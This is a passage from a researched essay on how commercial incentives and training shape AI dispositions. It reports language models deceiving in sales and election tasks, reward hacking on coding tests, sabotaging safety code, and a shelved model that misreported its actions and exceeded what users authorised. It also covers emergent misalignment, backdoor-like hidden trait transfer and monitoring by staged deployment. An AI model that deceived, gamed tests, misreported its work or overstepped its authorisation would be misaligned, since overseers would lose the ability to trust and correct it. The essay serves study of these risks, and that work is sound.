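| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Harmful behaviour rose in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention the material. In another, a trained model changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

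The abstract reports the increases as relative changes, which makes them sound larger. Its 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing refers to Llama going from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. The abstract pairs this with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but that gain came from the simpler version of the training, under which deception rose by 5.7 per cent. The election figures similarly combine one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation.

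It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the pressure to win. After the simpler training, Qwen's sales pitches did almost no better than the untrained model's, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. Fine-tuning a model on its own output may by itself change its honesty, and a comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would have helped to separate this effect from that of the pressure to win. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

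El and Zou checked part of the result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This is good evidence that the training made the descriptions more persuasive to readers, but it doesn't establish that the false claims persuaded them.

The experiment suggests that rewarding a model for success with an audience often makes it slightly less honest, and occasionally much less. It didn't simulate what happens after a sale. The simulated customers never received the watch case, so none could discover that it wasn't silicone and return it.

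### Advertising, subscriptions and code

A company's source of revenue affects which behaviours it has reason to reward in a chatbot. Advertisers pay for attention, so a chatbot with advertisements earns more if people send more messages and talk about things they might buy. Suppose each message brings in 1 cent from advertising and costs 0.4 cents in computing. The company earns 0.6 cents if the chatbot settles a question in one message, and 2.4 cents if it stretches the answer over four. If the user pays a flat subscription fee instead, the three extra messages bring in nothing and cost the company 1.2 cents.

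OpenAI has promised that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers, but it could keep that promise and still choose the version of ChatGPT that keeps people talking longest. When it announced its advertising plans in January 2026, OpenAI also said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic said the next month that Claude would not carry advertisements. Outsiders can see whether a chatbot shows advertisements, but they can't easily check what its training rewards, because companies don't publish their reward signals in enough detail.

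Subscriptions give a company less reason to waste people's time, but they don't remove the reward for flattery. Subscribers renew if they think the service is worth the money, and participants in Cheng's experiments were keener to return to the sycophantic chatbot. A flat fee also gives the company a reason to save on computing, which could favour answers that look complete but skip the hard part of the work. Neither source of revenue does much to discourage advice that pleases the user but goes wrong much later, when nobody connects the result with the chatbot.

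Code is a better commercial target because a programmer can check it by running it. Business customers often pay by the amount of text the model processes, so a long-winded model could earn more, but buyers can compare the bill with what the program does. Developers can also use automatic tests as a reward millions of times without asking anyone's opinion. For code, a customer who wants a working program wants much the same thing as a careful designer who wants a truthful, competent model.

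When tests are incomplete, training can reward bad code. A program can pass every test and still be insecure, or so badly organised that nobody can maintain it. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that fitted the particular tests instead of solving the general problem. Both kinds of code earn the same reward if they pass, so if code that only fits the tests is easier to find, the model will find it more often.

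### Work that nobody can check automatically

Most office work can't be tested the way a program can, by running it. In his newsletter piece *AI*, Parekh (2026) divides the market into coding, where the work can be checked by running it, and everything else, which he says is far larger and has no such test. A company that buys an AI system to write strategy papers may not find out for years whether the papers were any good.

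Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. They had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They describe these findings as first results and plan to update them as models improve. The three were also announcing a new research organisation whose work rests partly on their view that this gap is growing.

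Other evidence supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long they take a person. MIT Technology Review reported on METR's latest update in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

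This gap seems to depend more on how easily answers can be checked than on how many people would pay for them. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in both coding and mathematics, because software can check the answers in both. Yet far fewer people pay for mathematical proofs than for code. If demand were the main cause, ordinary office work should have improved faster than mathematics, because its market is much bigger.

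Commercial pressure could still widen the gap. A company can improve its coding model this quarter and sell it, but a reliable way to reward good judgement might take years to develop, and rivals could copy it. Meanwhile, the company has to score open-ended answers, and the cheapest measure is approval from users or paid raters, which rewards flattery most in areas where nobody can check whether it is justified.

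### When customers and courts object

Bad behaviour by an AI also costs its developer money. A business that catches its AI assistant lying may cancel the contract, and a company that sells unreliable agents will struggle to persuade anyone to give those agents access to bank accounts and private files. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train for honesty, and sometimes to give up a product.

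In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October to do complex tasks with less human help. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model was an improvement on "laziness" but didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised and didn't communicate well enough about its work. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose its actions.

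Misreporting work, like sycophancy, can win approval it doesn't deserve. A person who gives an agent a long task often reads only its final report, so a false claim of success can get the same approval as real success. OpenAI hasn't established publicly that this is why the model misbehaved. If it is, approval rewarded a fault that the company's own tests caught.

The decision is good evidence that a leading company will delay a product for safety reasons, even just before its annual developer conference. It is weaker evidence that the market disciplines companies, because executives who feared lawsuits or regulators, or who thought the model was dangerous, would have done the same. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but objects that a private company shouldn't be responsible for such a choice. A rival with less money in reserve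 might have released the model.

Courts can punish companies for faults that customers tolerate. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Prosecutors called this a reckless pursuit of profit (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026).

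OpenAI replied that it had built protections for younger users that many other AI products lack, such as parental controls and reminders to take a break. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months before the suits.

These are allegations, and eight lawsuits don't amount to eight separate investigations. The states share the same lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints. Still, the legal pressure is real, since Florida had sued in June and dozens of private cases were under way. In November, California accused the company of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), and Oregon sued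 over child safety the same week (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026). The eight states are following an approach that had already won $942 million from Meta, according to Newsroom America.

The courts are slow, though. Florida, the first state to sue, did so more than three years after ChatGPT came out, while OpenAI can retrain a model in weeks. Courts are also better at dealing with severe harm than with small harms to many people. A family can bring a transcript to court after a death, but hardly anyone will sue because a chatbot made them slightly too confident about a business plan. Some of the states go further and want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such restrictions would also protect people who never used ChatGPT.

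### Whether non-commercial training would do better

A chatbot that a university or charity trained on people's ratings would develop many of the same faults. Cheng's participants liked flattery because of human nature, and would have liked it just as much from a nonprofit's chatbot. Goertzel would rather have early AGI learn from education and medicine than from advertising, but a model can exploit the scores used in those fields too. A tutor trained on pupils' ratings could learn to praise poor work, and one trained on exam results could teach tricks that help only in exams.

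Non-commercial developers also use commercial models to rate training answers. When the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built its open model Tülu 3 in 2024, it used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate many of the answers used in training. Any bias GPT-4o had toward certain kinds of answers could have passed into Tülu 3, even though the institute wasn't building a product to sell.

Penalising a known fault helps less than one might expect. Suppose the model's answers to the business plan start out 50 per cent candid, 25 per cent obviously flattering and 25 per cent subtly flattering. Users still give both kinds of flattery 0.2 more reward than candour, and β is still 0.1. Training without a penalty produces 12 per cent candour and 44 per cent of each kind of flattery. Now the developer adds a grader that detects only obvious flattery and takes 0.4 off its reward. Candour rises to 21 per cent and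 obvious flattery almost disappears, but subtle flattery rises to 78 per cent. Williams and Carroll are similarly doubtful about further safety training and about having another model filter out bad answers.

Who does the training still makes some difference. A developer with no customers to lose can release a model that people enjoy less, and can wait a month before asking users whether the advice worked. A company could do both, but it may lose customers to a more pleasant chatbot before they can tell that its advice was better. A nonprofit can easily leave out user ratings altogether, but in the example that would only keep flattery at its original 50 per cent. To reduce it, somebody still has to recognise when praise is undeserved and reward the model for saying so.

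## Whether early training objectives survive later training

A developer can drop an old training objective at once, but any disposition it left in the weights may remain. An early objective can survive later training only as such a disposition, or because the next developer chooses it again.

To find out how far dispositions persist and spread, researchers have given language models a single undesirable behavior, then checked what else changed, how much of the behavior later training removed, and whether other models acquired it.

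### From insecure code to wider harm

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about subjects other than programming. On eight selected questions, such as how to make money quickly, it gave malicious or dangerous answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Its answers included praise for Nazis and harmful medical advice. The team used the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow task to general bad behaviour.

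Models in both control groups stayed well behaved. One group was trained on secure answers to the same requests, and the other on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley's team suggested that writing insecure code implies malice when it is slipped to an unsuspecting user, but not when the user requested it. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

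*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong answers about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Training on correct answers had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which matters for companies that reward answers because they look right.

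Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into simpler components called features. One feature was active in all the misaligned models they examined. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

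A language model probably has a villain persona before anyone fine-tunes it, because predicting text includes predicting what villains say. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by extracting the relevant structure from a model before any harmful training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and mostly found stories about villains and domination.

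A simplified calculation can explain the results of Betley's control groups. Suppose the odds that the model speaks as a malicious character, not a helpful one, start at 1 to 999. The malicious character puts a security hole in half of its programs and the helpful one in 1 per cent, so each insecure example multiplies the odds by 50. After two examples, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 that the character is malicious. But if the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the odds wouldn't change. Real training is much more gradual, and networks don't literally calculate these odds.

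On this account, a bad commercial objective can bring out a bad character already in the training text just by rewarding something that character would do.

### Cheating on tests

Companies train models on coding tasks with imperfect tests, though they don't set out to train them on insecure code. Imperfect tests can allow reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick that defeats the purpose of the task, such as ending a program before the tests can run.

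Anthropic studied the effects of reward hacking in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through either extra documents or its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on some of the company's real coding tasks, chosen because they allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12 per cent of the time. Further safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

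The researchers also tried adding a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This result is important evidence on inheritance. The model received the same rewards and learned the same tricks in both cases but ended up with a different disposition, so nobody could have predicted its disposition from the objective alone.

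In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would usually fail. As a control, they trained other copies on a version that blocked cheating. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment, which included blackmail and framing a colleague. Models given the reworded instructions also cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

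But Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from rewording. Wang and colleagues also found a milder problem to begin with. Their models that cheated on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but didn't show the broad malice that followed training on bad advice.

### How well good data repairs a model

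Bad behaviour that spreads easily may also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original level after 180 steps. The team warned that other kinds of misalignment might not respond to so little training.

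Stopping training early can prevent this misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the narrow task before they become misaligned. One model trained on insecure code could already do the task at step 8 and still behaved well elsewhere, but it became misaligned after 40 steps.

Other researchers have found that the repair can be incomplete in ways that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they asked it to format its answers like Python code, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41 per cent.

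The problem was much larger when good and bad examples were mixed in a single training run, as can easily happen in practice. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the data, GPT-4o seemed fine on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time when asked to use the code format. A model trained on a mixture containing recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous behaved well unless the prompt mentioned fishing or the sea.

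Rewording the instructions can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues retested Betley's control group, in which users asked for insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data behaved well on plain questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the question resembled the training requests. GPT-4o showed almost none of this misalignment.

The quick recovery may be due partly to a quirk of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers had different lengths. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly switch models between good and bad behaviour. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) also reports only partial success in repairing Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, an open model from Google. In one case, the repair reduced Llama's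 average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8.

These experiments used different models and training methods, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Together, they suggest that a developer who starts from existing weights can change most of a model's visible behaviour with little further training, but would have to know the original training data to choose the right tests for the behaviour that remains. The company that built a chatbot has that information, but another company that downloads the weights may not.

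### Why pretraining may last longer

Goertzel expects the lessons an AI learns early to go deeper than anything its developers add later. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a theory that supports this for pretraining. It treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. When new training disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

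(size of dataset) × (change in fit) ≈ constant.

If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text as safety training, a small amount of new training would disturb what the model learned in safety training 10,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The same rule describes springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. To test the first, they fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved copies along the way. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers always gave a lower error than the reverse, as the theory predicts, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is weak evidence, since the earlier copy's answers may have been easier to predict.

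The second test was better. It trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 bad ones. The models trained on the most good examples lost the good behavior fastest at first, and then the decline slowed. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. However, the theory depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the largest model tested had only 7 billion weights.

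If the theory is right, it undermines the worry about commercial objectives. Most of the training that fits a model to a market happens after pretraining and uses much less data, so its effects should be among the first that later training erases. The lasting effects would come from pretraining on internet text.

That text includes a lot about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the AI-related content of the data. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents about AIs facing a difficult choice. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

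The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one good and one bad option, such as whether to deceive its developers. They had written the artificial documents to match some of the scenarios but not others. The models chose the bad option this often, in per cent:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the documents matched | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
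| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9 | 6 |

All four models then had the same later training, which included 2.15 million conversations. On the matched scenarios, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on good examples. The early training therefore still had an effect, but the model trained on extra stories of bad AI unexpectedly behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because later training could more easily target behaviour that the model had learned to recognise.

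The timing mattered less than Goertzel's analogy with raising a child would suggest. After later training, models given the good documents only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining made bad choices 15.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent for models given them throughout. The good documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for most conditions, used two-option questions and left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on.

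Jose and Stastny found a similar failure. Before teaching their Llama model to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model expressed this view and defended it in debates, but after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than models not trained on the documents. They also cite Korbak and colleagues, who found that the effects of similar training often disappeared during later stages. Early training can influence a model, but developers can't yet rely on it to control what the model learns from a later objective.

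### Traits hidden in numbers

The experiments so far follow a single set of weights through several stages of training. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instead tested what happens when one model learns only from another's output. They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything but the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. Lists from a copy that had not been told to love owls had no such effect.

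The trait passed from teacher to student only when the two had the same base model or closely matched ones. A toy network with two weights can show why. Its predictions about numbers depend on the sum of the weights, and its preference for owls depends on the first weight alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its first weight, and therefore the sum, by 2. The student starts from the teacher's original weights and is trained to match the teacher's numbers. Ordinary training splits the correction evenly, adding 1 to each weight, so the student gains half the teacher's added preference for owls even though it trained only on numbers.

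In a large network, let δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how each weight affects the outputs on the number lists. If the penalty is squared error, the student's first small step is proportional to JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which can't be negative. So the student never starts by moving against the teacher's change, whatever the training data is about. But this calculation uses the same J for both networks. If the student has different starting weights, its liking for owls might depend on weights that have nothing to do with numbers, and the guarantee no longer applies.

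Even between identical models, the effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared in open models when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. LoRA saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named the wolf about 50 per cent of the time with the instructions used in training, but only 13 per cent without them, close to the original 9 per cent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer when training all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

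### Successors with different weights

Tang and colleagues also found that hidden traits can sometimes pass between different models, though usually much more weakly. They used Pythia, a family of small open models made for research. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students developed a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, the share fell to 19 per cent and the median gain to 0.8 points. But one of those students gained 61 points, so different weights don't guarantee that a trait won't pass. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after so much training that the student's general language ability got worse.

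Tests on larger models gave similar results. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million lists of numbers. Another Qwen model trained on these lists named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, but a Llama model trained on them did so in only a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

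Skills can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers made a student with the same base model better at counting letters, though still far less accurate than the teacher. A student with a different base, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as its control's 9.3 per cent. That student was able to learn the skill, since it reached 80.9 per cent when the researchers taught it directly.

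Ordinary language transmits traits between models better than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through text that the researchers had filtered to remove mentions of the trait. Without such a filter, a student model can copy its teacher's tone and opinions. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such transfer whatever the models' design. Networks that learn to predict the same selected text move towards the same predictions, as far as their abilities allow, even if they work quite differently inside.

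In a newer form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores each token. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment could also pass from teacher to student this way.

Starting from new weights removes most of what a successor could inherit from an older model through hidden signals, but the successor could still learn from the older model's writing or scores. A company could avoid nearly all of this inheritance by using data that older models neither wrote nor scored, if it could find enough.

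### After ten or twenty generations

A trait that passes from one model to the next may still fade over many generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by the previous generation. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the next generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth, an average relative loss of about 10 per cent per generation after the first drop. The original model didn't mention owls in any of its 300 answers.

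When the researchers removed the model's usual opening instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction they associated with the trait. Adding that difference to the original model made it mention owls in 19 per cent of answers, even without the instructions. A developer who tested only the student's answers would have thought the trait was gone.

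The experiment tested a harmless trait in one small model. The team picked two of its three chains partly because their first teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. A similar teacher that mostly wrote words instead of numbers did not pass on its trait, because the filter left its student very little to train on.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested seven more visible traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism. They trained each model on its predecessor's answers or documents, without trying to hide the trait. The traits mostly faded or stayed about the same and rarely grew stronger, though with enough data one lasted for at least 20 rounds. When the models trained on documents, a trait became clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. In the cases the team examined closely, the model usually also became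 less coherent, for example by answering almost entirely in emojis.

The exception resembles how companies keep updating a product. Each model continued from its predecessor's weights and was trained to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, gushing tone then grew stronger each round, sometimes to an extreme. When each round started again from the original weights, this growth mostly stopped. The setup assumes that users always prefer the newest model, which real users may not, and Roe and colleagues didn't test sycophancy this way. Still, the result gives companies a reason to return to older weights occasionally instead of always adjusting the latest ones.

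Dispositions from early training can therefore survive later training, but objectives as such do not. Rewarding a narrow behaviour can give a model a broad tendency, which a successor can acquire by starting from that model's weights or training on its output. That tendency may bear little resemblance to the original objective, as when training on insecure code led a model to praise Nazis. A later model would pursue advertising revenue only if it happened to acquire a disposition to do so, or if its owner trained it to do so again.

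The evidence for long chains is thin. The tested chains ran for ten generations with a hidden trait and about twenty with a visible one, but each generation was a short round of fine-tuning on a model with at most 32 billion weights. None included a new pretraining run, which commercial developers carry out periodically and which replaces all the old weights. After such a run, an old chatbot's habits could reach the new model only through the data and scores its developers used, including any of the chatbot's writing that had ended up on the web.

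## The case for building general ability from specialised services

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves everywhere, so one precaution is not to put every ability into the same model. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the AI industry can take this precaution and still reach general intelligence, by continuing to add specialised services until the whole collection can handle any task. This is a strong argument for the commercial path because companies would be developing AI safely by building products as they ordinarily do.

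### How a collection of services could be general

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translating a document is a service, and so is steering a car. AI research also consists of tasks, such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. They are only loosely connected, and none requires a worker who can do everything. His argument has three steps:

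1. By assumption, progress in AI lets people automate more and more human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Progress in AI will therefore let people automate more and more of AI research, which speeds up further progress.

In Drexler's version, this feedback happens across an industry. One service finds a better training method and another uses it to build a translator, but neither has to modify itself. Earlier writers expected the feedback to happen inside a single machine that kept rewriting itself.

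Eric Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. On this definition, a collection of AI services is general if some of them can build whatever new service a client asks for, even if no single service is general. He calls such a collection "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS.

The safety argument is that a service can be extremely capable without having any long-range goals. Excellent translation software might need a lot of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology, but it takes in one text, returns another and stops. Training it harder for speed and quality should remove any computation that doesn't contribute to either. The released version is also fixed, so its makers can test exactly what customers will use.

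Drexler concludes that a collection of services need not behave as a single agent, though critics might reply that many capable services working together would amount to a powerful one. Economists call an agent rational if its choices maximise the expected value of some score, called utility. A translator meets this definition trivially, but a group of rational agents may not. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and decide by majority vote. The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no score could describe its choices. A collection of services could still behave as a single agent, just as a company may pursue profit for decades even though its departments disagree.

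### Designing a drug

Suppose a company combines several specialised services to find a drug against a dangerous bacterium. One service searches the scientific literature and lists proteins the bacterium needs to survive, and the company's scientists choose one. A second service predicts the protein's shape, as AlphaFold does. A third generates a million molecules that might stick to it, and a fourth picks out the 10,000 that probably will. Other services check these 10,000 for toxicity and work out how to make them. The scientists then decide which to test in the laboratory, and regulators decide whether to allow trials in people.

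If no existing toxicity checker can handle the molecules, a development service trains a new checker and tests it on molecules whose effects are known, which gives the collection of services a new ability. Nobody has to give any system the goal of curing disease, and Drexler argues that automating biomedical research doesn't require anyone to define human welfare.

Separate services can also check one another. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 molecules are toxic, and a checker misses 10 per cent of them. One checker would let 500 toxic molecules through. Three checkers that make unrelated mistakes would let through 0.1³ of them, or 5. Drexler calls diversity essential to such checks.

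The example's weak point is planning. Somebody has to decide which services to use, in what order, and what to do when the first hundred molecules fail. If the scientists do this, they limit the speed of the project. If a planning service does it, that service controls all the others and has a goal that lasts for months, which makes it close to the kind of agent the design was supposed to avoid.

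### Learning from small releases

Companies that sell each new ability as soon as it works also learn about its faults early. Drexler expects large failures to come after smaller ones of the same kind, so developers should gain plenty of experience with AI that misbehaves without causing a catastrophe. A laboratory that kept its system secret until it was superhuman would miss this experience.

Self-driving cars are an example of how quickly a specialised service can build up ability. The maker collects data from every car, trains the software centrally and sends the improved version to the whole fleet. A situation that one car would meet once in a century turns up about every nine hours in a fleet of 100,000. If the software handles it badly and the maker corrects the fault promptly, few of the other cars ever encounter that fault.

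Releasing a service to many users can expose rare faults that ordinary testing would probably miss. Suppose a chatbot has a dangerous fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. A thousand test conversations have a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If the company releases the chatbot to 10,000 people who each have 50 conversations, the fault should appear about five times, and the chance of it appearing at least once is over 99 per cent.

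Some evidence supports this. Anthropic reviewed its Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before letting staff use it more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's account, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The institute wants developers to rely mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring, with repeated reviews of whether deployment may continue.

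The method works only if the early harm is small, somebody notices it, and the company can undo it. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o met all three conditions, since users complained at once and the company restored the old version within days. Bad advice that takes a year to cause harm doesn't meet the second condition. The steps also have to stay small, and a company that fears losing customers to a rival may take larger ones.

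### Aguirre's proposal to keep AI as a tool

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants much the same kind of AI as Drexler but doesn't trust the market to produce it. He describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one or two of these can be very useful and still leave people in control. For instance, AlphaFold is highly intelligent at one task, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but has little autonomy. He calls such systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could provide most of the benefits people hope to get from AGI, including new medicines. People could also combine these tools into larger systems and still oversee them.

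Drexler and Aguirre disagree about incentives. Drexler argues that self-modifying agents with broad goals offer "no compelling value", because customers pay for services and a collection of services could do anything such an agent could. Aguirre thinks the incentive to build such agents is enormous. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and a company that could replace workers might capture a significant fraction of it, whereas a tool that needs a worker to operate it earns much less.

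He therefore wants governments to limit the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, and to enforce the limits partly through security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable, which means they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from strict liability. Regulation would also be stricter for more dangerous systems.

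Strict liability fits the problem well because it makes the developer pay for harm to people who never bought the product. A fixed limit on computing would be harder to get right because algorithms keep improving, so a limit that was safe one year could be too loose a few years later.

Aguirre thinks that specialised tools are a good basis for a beneficial future, but that the companies now selling AI are abandoning them as fast as they can.

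### Whether tools stay tools

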